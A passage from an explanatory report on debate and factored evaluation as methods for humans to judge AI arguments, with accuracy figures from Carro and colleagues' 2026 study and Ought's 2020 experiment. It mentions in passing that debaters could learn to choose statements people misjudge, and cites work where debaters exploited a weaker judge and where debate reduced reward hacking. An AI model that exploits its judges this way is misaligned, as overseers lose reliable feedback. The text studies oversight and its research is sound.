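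Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger series of experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

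| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two models debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two models debate, then groups vote, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant, but people who guessed would be right half the time. A score of 57.6% is a large improvement on a low starting score, but it is still a poor basis for training. Confident judgements were more reliable. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer who kept only these would lose most of the feedback.

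Carro and colleagues assigned debaters the statements to argue for, so the debaters couldn't choose the ones that people were most likely to misjudge. Training could teach debaters to choose such statements. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training models through debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit a weaker model judging them.

These results don't show whether people judge a narrow point better than the whole question, because Carro and colleagues' judges read the entire debate and then chose between the original statements. An older experiment on factored evaluation by Ought (2020) comes closer to testing this. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, and in a longer version also with sub-claims, and another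 expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and Ought accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step was probably valid.

Judges were right 55% of the time when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations for and against it, and 69% when Ought divided the longer argument among different judges. Ought chose the best way to combine the judgements after seeing the results. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so it's unclear whether dividing the argument helped or harmed the judges. There were only about 50 reviews, and people judged every step, unlike in a debate.

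Some of the mistakes show how a narrow point can mislead. One expert falsely claimed that a film was about a group of high-school activists and quoted the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Details throughout the review made this clear, such as one character being a college graduate, but the opposing expert could hardly fit them into a short quotation. The judge had to decide from the quotations alone, and these made the false claim look true.
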